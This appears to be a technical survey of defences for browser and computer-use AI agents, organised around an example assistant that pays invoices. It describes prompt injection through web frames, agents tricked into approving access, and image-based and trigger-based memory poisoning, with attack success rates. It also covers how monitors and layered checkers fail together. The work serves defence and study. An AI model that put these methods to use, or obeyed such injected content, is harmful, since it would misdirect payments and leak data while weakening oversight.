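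A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to the rest of the computer. OS-Blind, for example, runs its agents inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one. If an agent deletes files there, the operator can restore the machine from a saved copy.

Hu and colleagues object that sandboxing assumes a program needs only a few resources, whereas computer-use agents typically have access to most of the tools on a user's system. The objection is weaker for an agent with a narrow job, such as the accounts assistant, which could run on a virtual machine with only a browser and the invoice folder. But a sandbox can't reverse a payment, because the money leaves through a connection the sandbox has to allow.

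### Network rules for browser agents

Because the same click can have many effects, it is easier to write rules for the requests that a browser sends to a website as a result. A rule for the accounts assistant might be:

```
allow   read account balance
allow   create payment   if payee is approved and amount ≤ €5,000
refuse  everything else
```

Under this rule, the software refuses any request to pay an unknown account, even if a fake button tricked the agent into triggering it. The rule would not stop a payment for a false amount below €5,000.

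Software can enforce such a rule only if it can identify which request creates a payment and where the payee and amount appear in it. The website's owner is best placed to provide these details. ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents by Meng and colleagues, enforces policies that websites provide. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, consider this approach promising but note that it relies on correct policies and makes more work for web developers. Banks have good reason to do that work, but small shops may never do it.

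### Keeping websites apart

Web browsers already stop websites from reading each other's data. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin (the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port) cannot read pages from another. A user can therefore have a bank's website and a hostile one open at the same time without the hostile site reading the bank balance. Browsers reinforce this policy with site isolation, which Lee, Keum and colleagues describe as running pages from different origins in separate processes.

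A browser agent can undermine this protection because it reads several sites on the user's behalf. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They built harmless test sites and asked each agent to summarise pages, read frames and tabs, and fill in forms. A frame is a window inside a web page that can show another site, such as an advertisement. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without its Agent Mode:

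| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
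| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The first four agents can both read another site's content and type it into a page, so a hostile site can steal that content if it gets the agent to follow an injection. The researchers demonstrated the complete theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, first with the outer page stealing data from a frame and then with a frame stealing data from the outer page. The second version is the more realistic threat because many sensitive sites block other pages from loading them in a frame, while ordinary pages often contain frames with advertisements.

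The researchers did not find a working injection for the other three. They tried only simple ones because they were examining the browsers' design, and more sophisticated injections might succeed. In these four browsers, the separation between sites depends entirely on the agent resisting prompt injection. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include an end-to-end injection attack.

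The researchers also found that Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. On their project page, they particularly caution users against Claude for Chrome because it could also run its own code inside pages, including in frames from other sites.

Firefox's agent was the safest because it could do very little. It receives only the text of the outer page, and only when the user presses a button to summarise the page. The University of Washington quotes Roesner as saying that making these browsers safe is "still an open question".

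*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) mainly recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. A strict version would give each site its own agent, with no shared memory. But many useful tasks involve several sites, such as Google's example of collecting ingredients from a recipe site and filling a basket at a shop.

Chrome uses Origin Sets to limit the agent to sites related to the task. The accounts assistant, for example, might have access only to the company's mailbox and the bank. An injected instruction to send the bank balance to a third website would then fail, though an instruction to send it by email might still work. A stronger rule would also restrict what data the agent can move between the two permitted sites.

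Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how Chrome selects relevant sites and whether hostile content could influence the selection. If a model selects the sites after reading a web page, the set L depends on the attacker's text, and the limit is really a monitor. Chrome also has a monitor, called a critic, which can reject an action and have the planning model try again. After repeated failures, the agent can return control to the user.

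### Asking the user

A confirmation step combines a limit with a human monitor. The software blocks a payment until a person judges that it is right and approves it. This protects the user only if the agent cannot approve the payment itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) shows that text on a web page can lead browser agents to approve access that the user never mentioned in the task. An approval button on an ordinary web page is therefore a weak safeguard. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest reserving some actions for real users through a secure interface, such as a prompt on the clerk's own phone.

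The prompt should also get its details from the payment request. If the agent writes the summary instead, it may repeat its own error and show the clerk the usual supplier as the payee.

People often approve things without checking them. Stuart Schechter and colleagues tested this with bank customers in 2007 by removing the personal image meant to prove the login page was genuine. Of the 25 participants using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. However, in a 2008 study by Serge Egelman, Lorrie Cranor and Jason Hong, 79 per cent of participants heeded a phishing warning that interrupted what they were doing, while only one heeded a warning that did not interrupt them.

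Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that repeated permission requests cause prompt fatigue and lead to less secure behaviour. Suppose the accounts assistant pays 200 invoices a week and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. A clerk who has to approve every payment will see only one fraudulent request every five weeks, after about 1,000 honest ones. By then, they will probably be pressing "approve" out of habit.

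If the software requires approval only for new accounts and unusually large amounts, the clerk might see ten requests a week. If the same fraudulent invoice triggers one of those rules, it would then be one request in 50. The clerk would also have time to phone the supplier.

Another way to reduce the number of permission prompts is to predict what the user would allow. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues surveyed users to identify what influences their permission decisions, and built a model to predict those decisions. This could work well for low-risk choices, such as reading a calendar. For payments, it would replace the agent's judgement with another model's and lose the main benefit of asking a person.

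### Changes between looking and clicking

An agent decides where to click by looking at a screenshot, but the screen may change before it clicks. A pop-up might appear under the pointer, or a late-loading advertisement might push the "cancel" button down to where "confirm" was. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that windows can change on their own and that permission prompts may appear after the agent has formed its plan.

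The risk grows with the delay. If changes near the target happen at random, at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a delay of t seconds is

1 − e^(−λt)

If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes between the agent's screenshot and its action is about 8 per cent for a five-second delay and 22 per cent for 15 seconds. A monitor that triples this delay therefore makes the problem worse, even if its judgement is perfect. An attacker who controls part of the page can do more damage than random changes, for example by waiting to change it until the agent has probably taken its screenshot.

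A fresh check just before the click leaves less time for the page to change unnoticed. The software takes a new screenshot of the area around the target and compares it with the one the agent used. If they differ, it cancels the click and has the agent look again. Comparing only this area avoids false alarms from clocks and animations elsewhere on the page. In the example, if the final check and click take a tenth of a second, the chance of a random change falls to about 0.2 per cent.

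The check can still miss a change that leaves the picture the same, such as a new destination behind an identical button. When the page's DOM is available, the software can also confirm that the same button is still there and leads to the same address. Even then, it could miss a very fast change.

To close the gap completely, the system has to pause the action itself while checking it. AgentSentinel does this for operations on the computer by suspending the process during the audit. Network software can do the same for a payment by holding the request, checking the payee and amount, and releasing exactly that request.

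Human approval needs the same protection, because a clerk may take ten minutes to answer a prompt. The approval should apply only to the account number and amount that the clerk saw. If either changes in the meantime, the bank should refuse the payment and the software should ask the clerk again.

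## Protecting long-term memory

Several of the defences above rely on the stored record of the supplier's account number. The example plan takes the account number from that record, software compares new invoices with it, and a clerk may have to approve a payment only when the invoice and the record differ. An attacker who can change the record defeats all of these defences at once.

### The memory cycle

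Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, describe the cycle for an assistant that remembers conversations. Turn i consists of the user's message uᵢ, the assistant's reply aᵢ and perhaps an image xᵢ. The system first encodes the turn as a vector:

eᵢ = Encoder(uᵢ, aᵢ, xᵢ)

It stores this vector with the original text and image. When a new query q arrives, the system encodes it too, and retrieves the k entries in memory M with the most similar vectors:

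R(q, M, k) = the k entries i with the highest sim(Encoder(q), eᵢ)

Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The model then generates its response from the query and the retrieved entries.

The formula has no term for who wrote an entry or whether it is true. Suppose the accounts assistant looks up a printer's bank details, and the closest entries are one from an attacker's invoice, which scores 0.84, and one the finance manager typed, which scores 0.81. The attacker's entry ranks higher.

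Some systems store images and show them to the model again at recall. Mem0, a commercial memory system, instead has a model describe each image, extracts separate facts from the description and searches only those facts. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, note that converting images to text makes memories compact and easy to edit but can lose detail that nobody expected to need. A false description also can't be checked later unless the system keeps the original image.

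### Why poisoning outlasts the session

An injection on a web page normally stops working once the page leaves the model's input, but a planted memory stays in the database and can return whenever a query resembles it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that filtering the current input cannot repair this harm, because the false content is already stored.

A delay between planting a memory and using it does not weaken the attack much. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, placed up to eight unrelated sessions between the two, and attacks on undefended agents still succeeded 51 to 61 per cent of the time. One false account number stored in memory could misdirect every later payment to a supplier until somebody noticed.

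Agents rarely recall some planted memories until a particular signal appears. In *MemVenom*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a few linked entries, containing text and images, to the memory of web agents. A visual mark on a web page caused the agents to recall them. Without the mark, the agents rarely did so, and ordinary testing would therefore probably miss the entries. On three agents using GPT-5.4, the attack led to an unauthorised financial operation in 28.6, 34.8 and 75.2 per cent of cases.

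MemVenom requires an attacker who can add entries to the memory, for example through a shared collection or a third-party data source. Restricting who can write to the memory would therefore prevent the attack. The next two attacks need less access because the user uploads the harmful image.

### False memories from altered images

Bouzidi and colleagues' attack, Lucid, changes only the pixels of an image, by up to 16/255. They computed the changes on three public vision encoders, without access to the target agent. A compromised image host, or an app that relays photographs to the agent, could make such changes.

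Lucid can corrupt the memory of an event that the user has described, by altering the image but leaving the conversation intact. It can also plant a memory on a new topic, where no earlier conversation contradicts the image. The researchers tested both on five memory systems with GPT-4o, using conversations from a benchmark called Mem-Gallery:

| Memory system | How it finds entries | Corrupting a memory | Planting a memory |
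|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG | Ranks one list by similarity | 81.5% | 75.0% |
| UniversalRAG | Chooses a text or image search first | 79.3% | 56.3% |
| Mem0 | Searches extracted facts | 61.8% | 37.5% |
| AUGUSTUS | Combines similarity with concept tags | 48.3% | 43.8% |
| NGMemory | Follows links between similar entries | 37.2% | 81.3% |
| Reported average | | 61.6% | 58.4% |

The five results for planting actually average 58.8 per cent, but the difference hardly matters compared with how success was defined. An attempt to corrupt a memory counted as successful if the agent's response resembled the attacker's chosen image, whether or not the user received a wrong answer. Correct answers fell by only about 17 per cent, partly because the text of the conversation often contained the answer.

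It is also unclear how much of the corruption result depends on pixels alone. According to the paper's summary of the test conditions, the caption comes from the altered image, but the appendix describes a script that replaces the stored caption with one repeating the false claim. If the script supplied the captions in the full attack, the 61.6 per cent figure overstates what an attacker can do by altering pixels.

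The choice of model affected corruption attacks more than planting attacks. With UniversalRAG as the memory, corruption succeeded in 6.0 per cent of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.7 per cent against GPT-4.1. Planting succeeded in 56.3 per cent against Haiku and 81.3 per cent against GPT-4.1.

In *Visual Inception*, Qian (2026) similarly attacks a shopping agent's memory. In one example, a user uploads a living-room photograph that an attacker has altered. When the user later asks for a desk, the agent recalls the photograph and favours the attacker's brand. In simulated shopping, interior design and travel sessions, 85.1 per cent of final recommendations matched the attacker's goal. Qian traced most of these to the poisoned memory, partly by checking what the agent did without it, and reports an attributed success rate of 82.3 per cent.

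### Cleaning the image before captioning

Cleaning has to happen before a model describes the image, because a false description is ordinary text and no longer depends on the altered pixels. Bouzidi and colleagues compared two ways of cleaning images with three checks on text or search results. They planted memories in four systems, using GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | AUGUSTUS | MuRAG | NGMemory | UniversalRAG | Mean |
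|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Blur, radius 4 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| JPEG compression, quality 25 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Language model judges the caption | 31.2% | 31.2% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 35.9% |
| Filter for captions that drift from the topic | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 18.8% | 32.8% |
| Filter for unusual search results | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% |

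Every result for a single system is a multiple of 1/16, which suggests that each is based on only 16 planted images. A rise from 31.2 to 37.5 per cent would then be one more successful attack. Across the four systems, 10 of 64 attacks would have succeeded with blur and 12 with compression, so there is no good reason to prefer one to the other. The drop from 23 successes with no defence is more convincing, although the 64 cases are probably not independent because the four systems seem to have received the same images.

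Blur worked by making the stored description less likely to contain the attacker's claim. The systems still recalled the planted entries at least 87.5 per cent of the time.

These settings are strong, and the benchmark's questions rarely required reading fine print. A blur of radius 4 could easily make an account number illegible. The assistant could read the number from the original and blur only the stored picture, but the number would then have no protection. Bouzidi and colleagues also warn that stealthier attacks may survive both treatments.

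Qian tested diffusion purification on photographs as users uploaded them. The method adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it. This took 0.3 seconds per image and cut attributed success from 82.3 to 45.2 per cent. An improved version continues until the image's encoding is close to the average encoding of the user's harmless earlier images. New users have no such average, so the system uses the average for the image's category. The process could also make an unusual but genuine image look more typical than it was.

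### Controlling what may be written

*The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they operate when the agent writes an entry, when it reads one, or just before it acts on one. Blocking a false entry before it is written would be best, because there would be nothing to recall or repair.

Screening the content of memories is a poor way to protect them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a four-stage filter that detected 83.2 per cent of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5 per cent of harmless texts full of suspicious words, but the filter blocked none of 360 poisoned memories. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) explains that filters can miss a poisoned memory because it can look like a valid fact, policy or past experience and contain no command to detect. The caption judge in the Lucid tests failed for much the same reason, because it had only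 a fluent, plausible description and could not compare it with the true contents of the image.

The models' own caution gives uneven protection. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six current models in a job much like the accounts assistant's. Each model worked through 60 simulated sessions, reading documents about 20 invented companies and handling requests such as paying an invoice or sending a report. Over five versions of this workload, each model encountered 150 planted items, including false payout accounts and standing instructions to copy material to an outsider.

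Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, saved every planted item, while Claude Haiku 5.5 saved only 6 per cent. Attacks on the five commercial models worked better when they sounded like an ordinary supplier. Plain statements that a detail "is now" something else led to a saved entry in 132 of 250 cases, compared with 34 of 290 for blunt text such as "Ignore the earlier setting".

Caution also kept out true information. The documents also contained eight genuine payout accounts, of which Haiku saved three and GPT-6 Luna none.

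A more reliable approach is to restrict what kinds of entry a document can create, regardless of how convincing it is. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* recommends narrow write policies of this type. One for the accounts assistant might be:

```
allow   save invoice number, date and amount
refuse  save or change a bank account   unless a clerk enters it
refuse  save instructions found in documents
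```

This policy would have stopped the March invoice from changing the account that the assistant used in April. It would also block a real change of account until a clerk entered it, but the company should be checking any such change with the supplier anyway.

A write rule has to cover the whole entry. In the Lucid tests, the topic filter blocked 17 of 20 planted captions but helped only UniversalRAG, because the other systems could still find the entry, with the altered image attached, through the user's message.

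### Recording provenance

An agent often has to remember information from untrusted sources. Provenance labels let the agent keep this information but restrict how it is used. Louck's system labels each memory entry with one of four origins: the user, a trusted tool, the agent's own notes or an untrusted outside source. Content from an untrusted source can appear in an answer, but it cannot by itself authorise a consequential action such as a payment.

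Motwani compared labels that the model could see but ignore with labels that software enforced. Under enforcement, using an untrusted value for a real action required the simulated user's approval. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action:

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
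| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

In all 990 cases where the models had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, they chose the trusted entry. The models differed when only an untrusted entry was available, as with a new supplier. Llama acted on it in 347 of 349 cases, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did. A company that relies on visible labels would have to repeat this test whenever it changed models.

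Llama's remaining 5 per cent came from the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten. When the user approved half of them, the rate rose to 15.3 per cent. The planted texts were fixed templates, so an adaptive attacker might do better where the model only sees the labels. Better wording would not bypass the enforced rule directly, but it could make a person more likely to approve a bad request.

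Enforcement slightly reduced the share of requests completed without involving the user. With no attacker, that share was 86 per cent for every model, compared with 89 to 100 per cent before enforcement. The remaining 14 per cent came from 15 legitimate facts in outside documents, spread over 105 requests. Each fact required one question or confirmation when the agent first needed it, and the system then stored the answer as the user's own statement. For the accounts assistant, this would mean one check for each new supplier or changed account, not one for every invoice.

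### Testing the argument for provenance

The case for provenance rests on four premises:

1. Software gives every memory a label that reflects its true origin.
2. The label survives when the agent summarises, merges or copies the memory.
3. Only trusted sources can raise the label.
4. Software checks the labels before every consequential action.

If all four hold, an untrusted memory cannot authorise such an action by itself, however persuasive it is. Each can fail, though.

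Visual Inception exposes a weakness in how systems determine origin. Qian tested a provenance defence that recorded when and from where each image arrived, and checked that nobody had changed it since. The defence reduced attributed attack success only from 82.3 to 79.8 per cent. The user had uploaded the image legitimately and it had not changed in storage, so the records were accurate, but they did not cover what had happened to the image before upload.

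Louck's rule would need an adjustment to solve this problem, because it lets content from the user's channel authorise actions. As in the two-model design, the software should trust only the words the clerk types and treat everything in an uploaded photograph as outside content.

Labels can also disappear when an agent rewrites its memories. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can turn text from a web page into what looks like the user's history or an earlier confirmation. To prevent this, a new entry should take the lowest label of anything that contributed to it, as combined data does in Fides:

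label(new entry) = min(label(source 1), …, label(source n))

Louck applies the same principle to tools, so that a trusted tool cannot make an attacker's text trustworthy by repeating it.

Louck tested this design with a model checker, a program that explores every possible state of a small system. With three memory slots and up to two sessions, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states. A partly manual argument extends the result to larger systems. Louck also ran eight models, most of them from 2025, against attacks that tried to disguise a memory's origin. The attacks succeeded 68 per cent of the time without a defence, 47 per cent with a breakable record of how each entry was derived, and never with the inherited labels. The rule prevents these attacks by design, so the experiment is mainly evidence that the software implements it correctly.

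Raising a label requires support from outside the suspicious memory. Louck accepts either two independent trusted sources, such as an internal register and a confirmation from the bank, or the user's fresh approval of the exact action. Two copies of the same web page do not count. But independence can be hard to establish. If someone in purchasing updated the supplier register from the attacker's email, both would contain the same false information. Motwani similarly notes that a user might answer the agent's question by reading the planted value from the same email.

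The final check covers only actions that someone has classified as consequential. Recommending a desk would probably not qualify, so even a correct label would not stop the outcome in Visual Inception. Louck reports that memories continued to bias ordinary answers under every defence tested, including the new one.

A provenance label cannot establish whether a memory is true, but a system can still use it to decide which actions the memory may authorise. For example, the system could record new bank details from a photographed invoice as a proposed change, and update the account on file only if the finance manager approves.

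The amount is a harder case because it normally comes from the invoice. A strict rule would require approval for every payment. A more practical rule might accept an amount that matches a purchase order or falls below a limit. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* proposes checking provenance separately for each value in a tool call, so the account and the amount could have different rules.

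### Separating users and tasks

Even a correctly labelled memory need not be available everywhere. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues use the word "scope" for the users, tasks, tools, times and groups that may use a memory. Software can apply the scope before the similarity search:

R(q, M_s, k), where M_s contains only the entries permitted for this user and task

An attacker can make an entry more similar to a query, but similarity cannot move it into M_s. This is especially useful for shared memories, such as the company knowledge base that group-chat members poisoned in the GreyZone tests. Qian also warns that images on sharing platforms could enter many users' memories, so separate storage would not stop an image that each user uploads independently.

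The accounts assistant could keep a separate record for each supplier. An email from one supplier could then never change another's bank details. A forged invoice in March could still affect a payment to the same supplier in April, so the assistant would also need the write rule or an approval.

Trusted and untrusted entries also need to stay apart when the system merges memory entries. In Motwani's experiment, the system merged entries on the same topic every five sessions. If it merged the user's stated account with a planted note, the merged entry kept only the newer value and took the lower trust label and an expiry date. Under attack, Sonnet could not find a needed detail in 12 per cent of requests when the system merged entries across trust levels, compared with 2 per cent when the enforced rules kept those levels apart.

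Merging memories also caused problems when there was no attacker, because the user's own answers became untrusted and the model asked for them again. Of Gemini's 155 questions to the user, 80 were about details the user had already given. Giving a merged memory the lowest trust label among its sources is therefore safe, but it can gradually make useful memories unusable unless the system keeps the trusted originals.

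### Checking what is recalled

CognitiveGuard, Qian's defence against Visual Inception, adds a check at recall to the image purification at upload. It first makes a plan using all the recalled memories. It then removes one memory m, plans again and measures how much the result has changed:

D(m) = 1 − cos(S(plan with m), S(plan without m))

S converts each plan into a vector that represents its meaning. If the two plans have the same meaning, the cosine between their vectors is 1 and D is 0. The system flags a memory when D is above 0.7, meaning the cosine is below 0.3. A language model also rates the memory's relevance to the request from 1 to 5, and the system flags ratings of 1 or 2.

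Qian compared several defences on the simulated agent:

| Defence | Attributed success | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | None |
| Input filter | 71.5% | 0.1 seconds per query |
| Purification only | 45.2% | 0.3 seconds per image |
| CognitiveGuard, lite version | 12.1% | 0.3 seconds per image and 1.5 per query |
| CognitiveGuard, full version | 8.3% | 0.3 seconds per image and 6.5 per query |

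The full version removes each of five recalled memories in turn. Running these checks in parallel reduces the delay to 1.8 seconds per query without changing the success rate. Lowering the threshold for D to 0.5 would cut attributed success to 5.1 per cent but raise the false-positive rate from 3.2 to 12.4 per cent.

An attacker who prepared for both purification and the recall check succeeded in 18.4 per cent of cases, or 24.7 per cent when the attack also targeted the majority vote among the model's relevance ratings. CognitiveGuard still helped considerably, but the 8.3 per cent result is for an attacker who had not adapted to it. CognitiveGuard also did worse on healthcare tasks, where attributed success was 18.5 per cent and false positives were 8.2 per cent until Qian recalibrated it.

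The divergence test suits recommendations better than payments. If a planted memory changes only the account number, the plan with or without that memory is still to pay €1,840 to the same supplier. The two versions of the plan would have almost the same meaning, so D would probably be close to zero. Removing the only genuine record of a supplier's account might cause a false alarm by changing the plan from paying to asking a clerk. The relevance rating would not help, because a false account number is highly relevant to a payment. Software should therefore compare the payee, account and amount directly.

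Removing one memory at a time also fails when two planted entries contain the same account. Removing either leaves the other in place, so the plan does not change, D is zero, and neither entry looks suspicious. Qian found that two poisoned memories with the same goal had a stronger effect than one, but left a full test of removing several at once to later work because the number of combinations grows quickly.

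Consensus checks compare memories with each other. Qianshan Wei and colleagues proposed one, A-MemGuard, in 2025. It compares the reasoning the agent would draw from several related memories and looks for any that differs from the rest. It also records past failures as separate "lessons", which the agent consults before later actions. Qian cites this work, but Qian's provenance defence has no consensus step, so its poor result is not evidence against A-MemGuard.

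For the accounts assistant, a consensus check could catch a single forged invoice that conflicts with two years of payments. It would be less useful for a new supplier, because there would be no payment history to check the invoice against. It could also reject a legitimate change of account, since more records would contain the old number than the new one.

Attackers can also create a false majority. If the assistant compares three recalled invoices, two forged ones would outnumber the genuine one. Counting independent sources instead of entries would prevent this, because two invoices from the same unknown sender would count only once. The consensus check would then depend on accurate records of where each entry came from.

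Other checks at recall have offered limited protection. The search filter in the Lucid tests removed entries with low similarity to the query, but attackers design planted entries to be similar to it. In MemVenom, fixed safety rules reduced the attack's success from 94.0 to 77.7 per cent on one agent and from 80.2 to 76.0 per cent on another. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, reduced it to 75.9 per cent on the first agent and 50.7 per cent on the second.

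Ranking memories partly by trust has problems. *Utility Under Attack* tested a score that combined similarity with a bonus for trusted sources. In at least one test, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no defence. The score could also prevent an untrusted memory from ever ranking above a moderately similar trusted one, which would hide legitimate information from outside sources. It is safer to let the agent recall such information and restrict what it can do with it.

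### Deleting and repairing memories

When somebody discovers a forged invoice, deleting the invoice is not enough. The assistant may have copied the account number into a note, and later merged the note into the supplier's record. Each entry therefore needs a list of all the sources that contributed to it, including those it inherited from earlier entries. To retract source s, the system deletes every memory m for which

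s ∈ sources(m)

Motwani tested this by retracting every document that contained a planted item. Without source records, 67 to 93 per cent of the planted items that the models had saved remained, because the agents' notes did not identify the documents they came from. With source records, none remained. But the experiment did not measure how much legitimate memory was also lost. Its source labels applied to whole sessions, so a genuine fact noted in the same session as a forged invoice would also have been deleted. Recording sources for each fact would reduce this loss.

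Automatic expiry limits the damage from planted memories that nobody discovers. Motwani's system deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. These deletions also removed real information. With no attacker, between 1 and 7 per cent of requests under enforcement needed a detail that the agent had lost or never saved. An attacker who knows the expiry period can also try to make the agent use a planted memory before it expires.

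Deletion does not bring back a value that the attacker overwrote. The system needs earlier versions of the supplier's record to restore the last account a trusted person approved. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the memory cycle. Across the 435 works they classified, research focused more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it.

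The company also has to find payments that relied on the false record. Louck's system keeps a log in which each record includes a hash of the one before it, so later changes can be detected. The log did not reduce attack success in Louck's tests, but it could help a clerk identify which payments to investigate and ask the bank to recall.

The process for repairing memory needs protection too, because an attacker might report a genuine invoice as fraudulent to get the correct account deleted, which could make a false one easier to plant. Planted values succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 86 per cent of cases when the user had never supplied the detail, compared with 42 per cent when they contradicted something the user had said. Retracting a supplier's bank details should therefore require the same approval as changing them.

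## Combining the defences into one architecture

None of these defences covers every kind of attack. A write rule protects the supplier's record but does nothing about a fake button, and a payment limit does nothing about a misread amount below the limit. A company would therefore use several together, which security engineers call defence in depth.

### What layering assumes

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual argument: no single technique is reliable enough, so a system should stay safe even when some of its protections fail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as arithmetic. If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all k layers is

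m₁ · m₂ · … · mₖ

The share of attacks that get through several layers depends on how often each layer misses the attacks that earlier layers missed, as with an agent and its monitor. Three layers that each miss 10 per cent of attacks let through 0.1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if every image that gets past one layer also gets past the other two.

Even a small overlap in the attacks that the layers miss lets many more through. Suppose each of the three layers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If 2 per cent of attacks deceive all three, and the layers fail independently on the rest, about 2.05 per cent get through, roughly 20 times the 0.1 per cent expected if all failures were independent. An attacker who finds an attack that works can also keep using it.

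Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested this idea and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Nogueira and colleagues found a similar pattern in code written by 12 language models. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent.

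### Which defences fail together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap for software that checks an agent's actions before they run. The test included 560 actions that a checker should block. One checker used 174 fixed text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of checkers | Each misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
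|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. For two layers with a joint miss rate P, this is

n = ln P / ln √(m₁ · m₂)

The two judges together are equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the patterns combined with a judge are equivalent to about 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

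The sample was too small to show that the patterns and the judges fail independently, and nobody adapted the actions to evade them. A defence can also fail independently of the others and still add little. The patterns missed 52.9 per cent of the cloud-computing actions, which they were not written for. Adding cloud patterns cut the pattern checker's overall misses by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company should therefore measure what a new defence adds to the ones it already has.

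Yang's results also depend on how actions that a judge refers to a person are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if the person stops all of them and 9.8 per cent if the person stops none.

Yang tested only text, but failures on images overlap too. Pop-ups refined against one model worked on agents built on two others, perturbations transfer between vision encoders, and a second model failed to catch the altered banner that deceived CaMeL-NOVA. Defences are more likely to fail separately when they rely on different information:

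| Pair of defences | What would defeat both | Same cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Image clean-up and a hardened encoder | A clearly printed instruction | Yes |
| A trained model and an injection detector | A false claim that contains no command | Yes |
| Two models viewing one screenshot | An exact copy of a genuine button | Yes |
| An injection detector and a list of approved payees | Wording that evades the detector, plus an attacker's account on the list | No |
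| A model that reads the amount and a purchase order | A misread amount, plus a false order for the same sum | No |

Defences that work quite differently can still use the same data. Several of the accounts assistant's defences, for example, use the stored supplier record. If that record is false, the bank can still refuse a payment based on it, provided the bank keeps its own list of approved payees that the assistant cannot edit.

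### Three published architectures

Three of the works cited earlier try to organise defences for a whole agent:

| Framework | How it divides the problem | Main gap | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) | Perception, decision and execution, at four stages from creation to maintenance | No defence against perturbations in its basic set of controls | Nothing new |
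| *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) | Seven layers and four time scales | Leaves out traditional research on image perturbations | Nothing new; it maps 116 papers |
| Sun, Chang and colleagues | Six flows of information, including memory and messages between agents | No tests of defences for memory or cooperating agents | 15 defences |

Chen, Liu and colleagues assign each problem to the earliest stage at which somebody could have prevented it. In their example, an agent has to download one invoice, but a banner on the page contains an instruction to export the full session history. If the agent has broad permission to upload files, part of the fault lies in how the company deployed it, even though the harm appears only later. Their basic controls are narrow actions, records of where content came from, restricted permissions, checks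 during use with human approval, and repeated testing after updates. These controls complement each other, but nobody has tested them as a set.

Kexin Chu, who wrote the survey, argues for defences at every layer. Chu's theorem is that a defence that reads only one layer's data cannot detect or block an attack whose content exists only in another. This follows from the assumptions, but real attacks usually cross layers. For example, a false account number in memory eventually becomes a payment request, which a payment limit can block without detecting the false memory. The theorem is a good reason not to rely on one detector, but it does not show that every agent needs a separate defence at all seven layers.

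Chu's map has 28 cells, one for each combination of layer and time scale. Seven have no claimed defence, and Chu says three of those contain documented attacks. The number is probably four, because elsewhere the survey counts six papers in another of the seven, which covers dormant attacks on the underlying model, such as backdoors. Chu did not test the defences claimed for the other 21 cells. The survey also found no benchmark for attacks that span several sessions, a gap that Motwani's 60-session memory test has since begun to fill.

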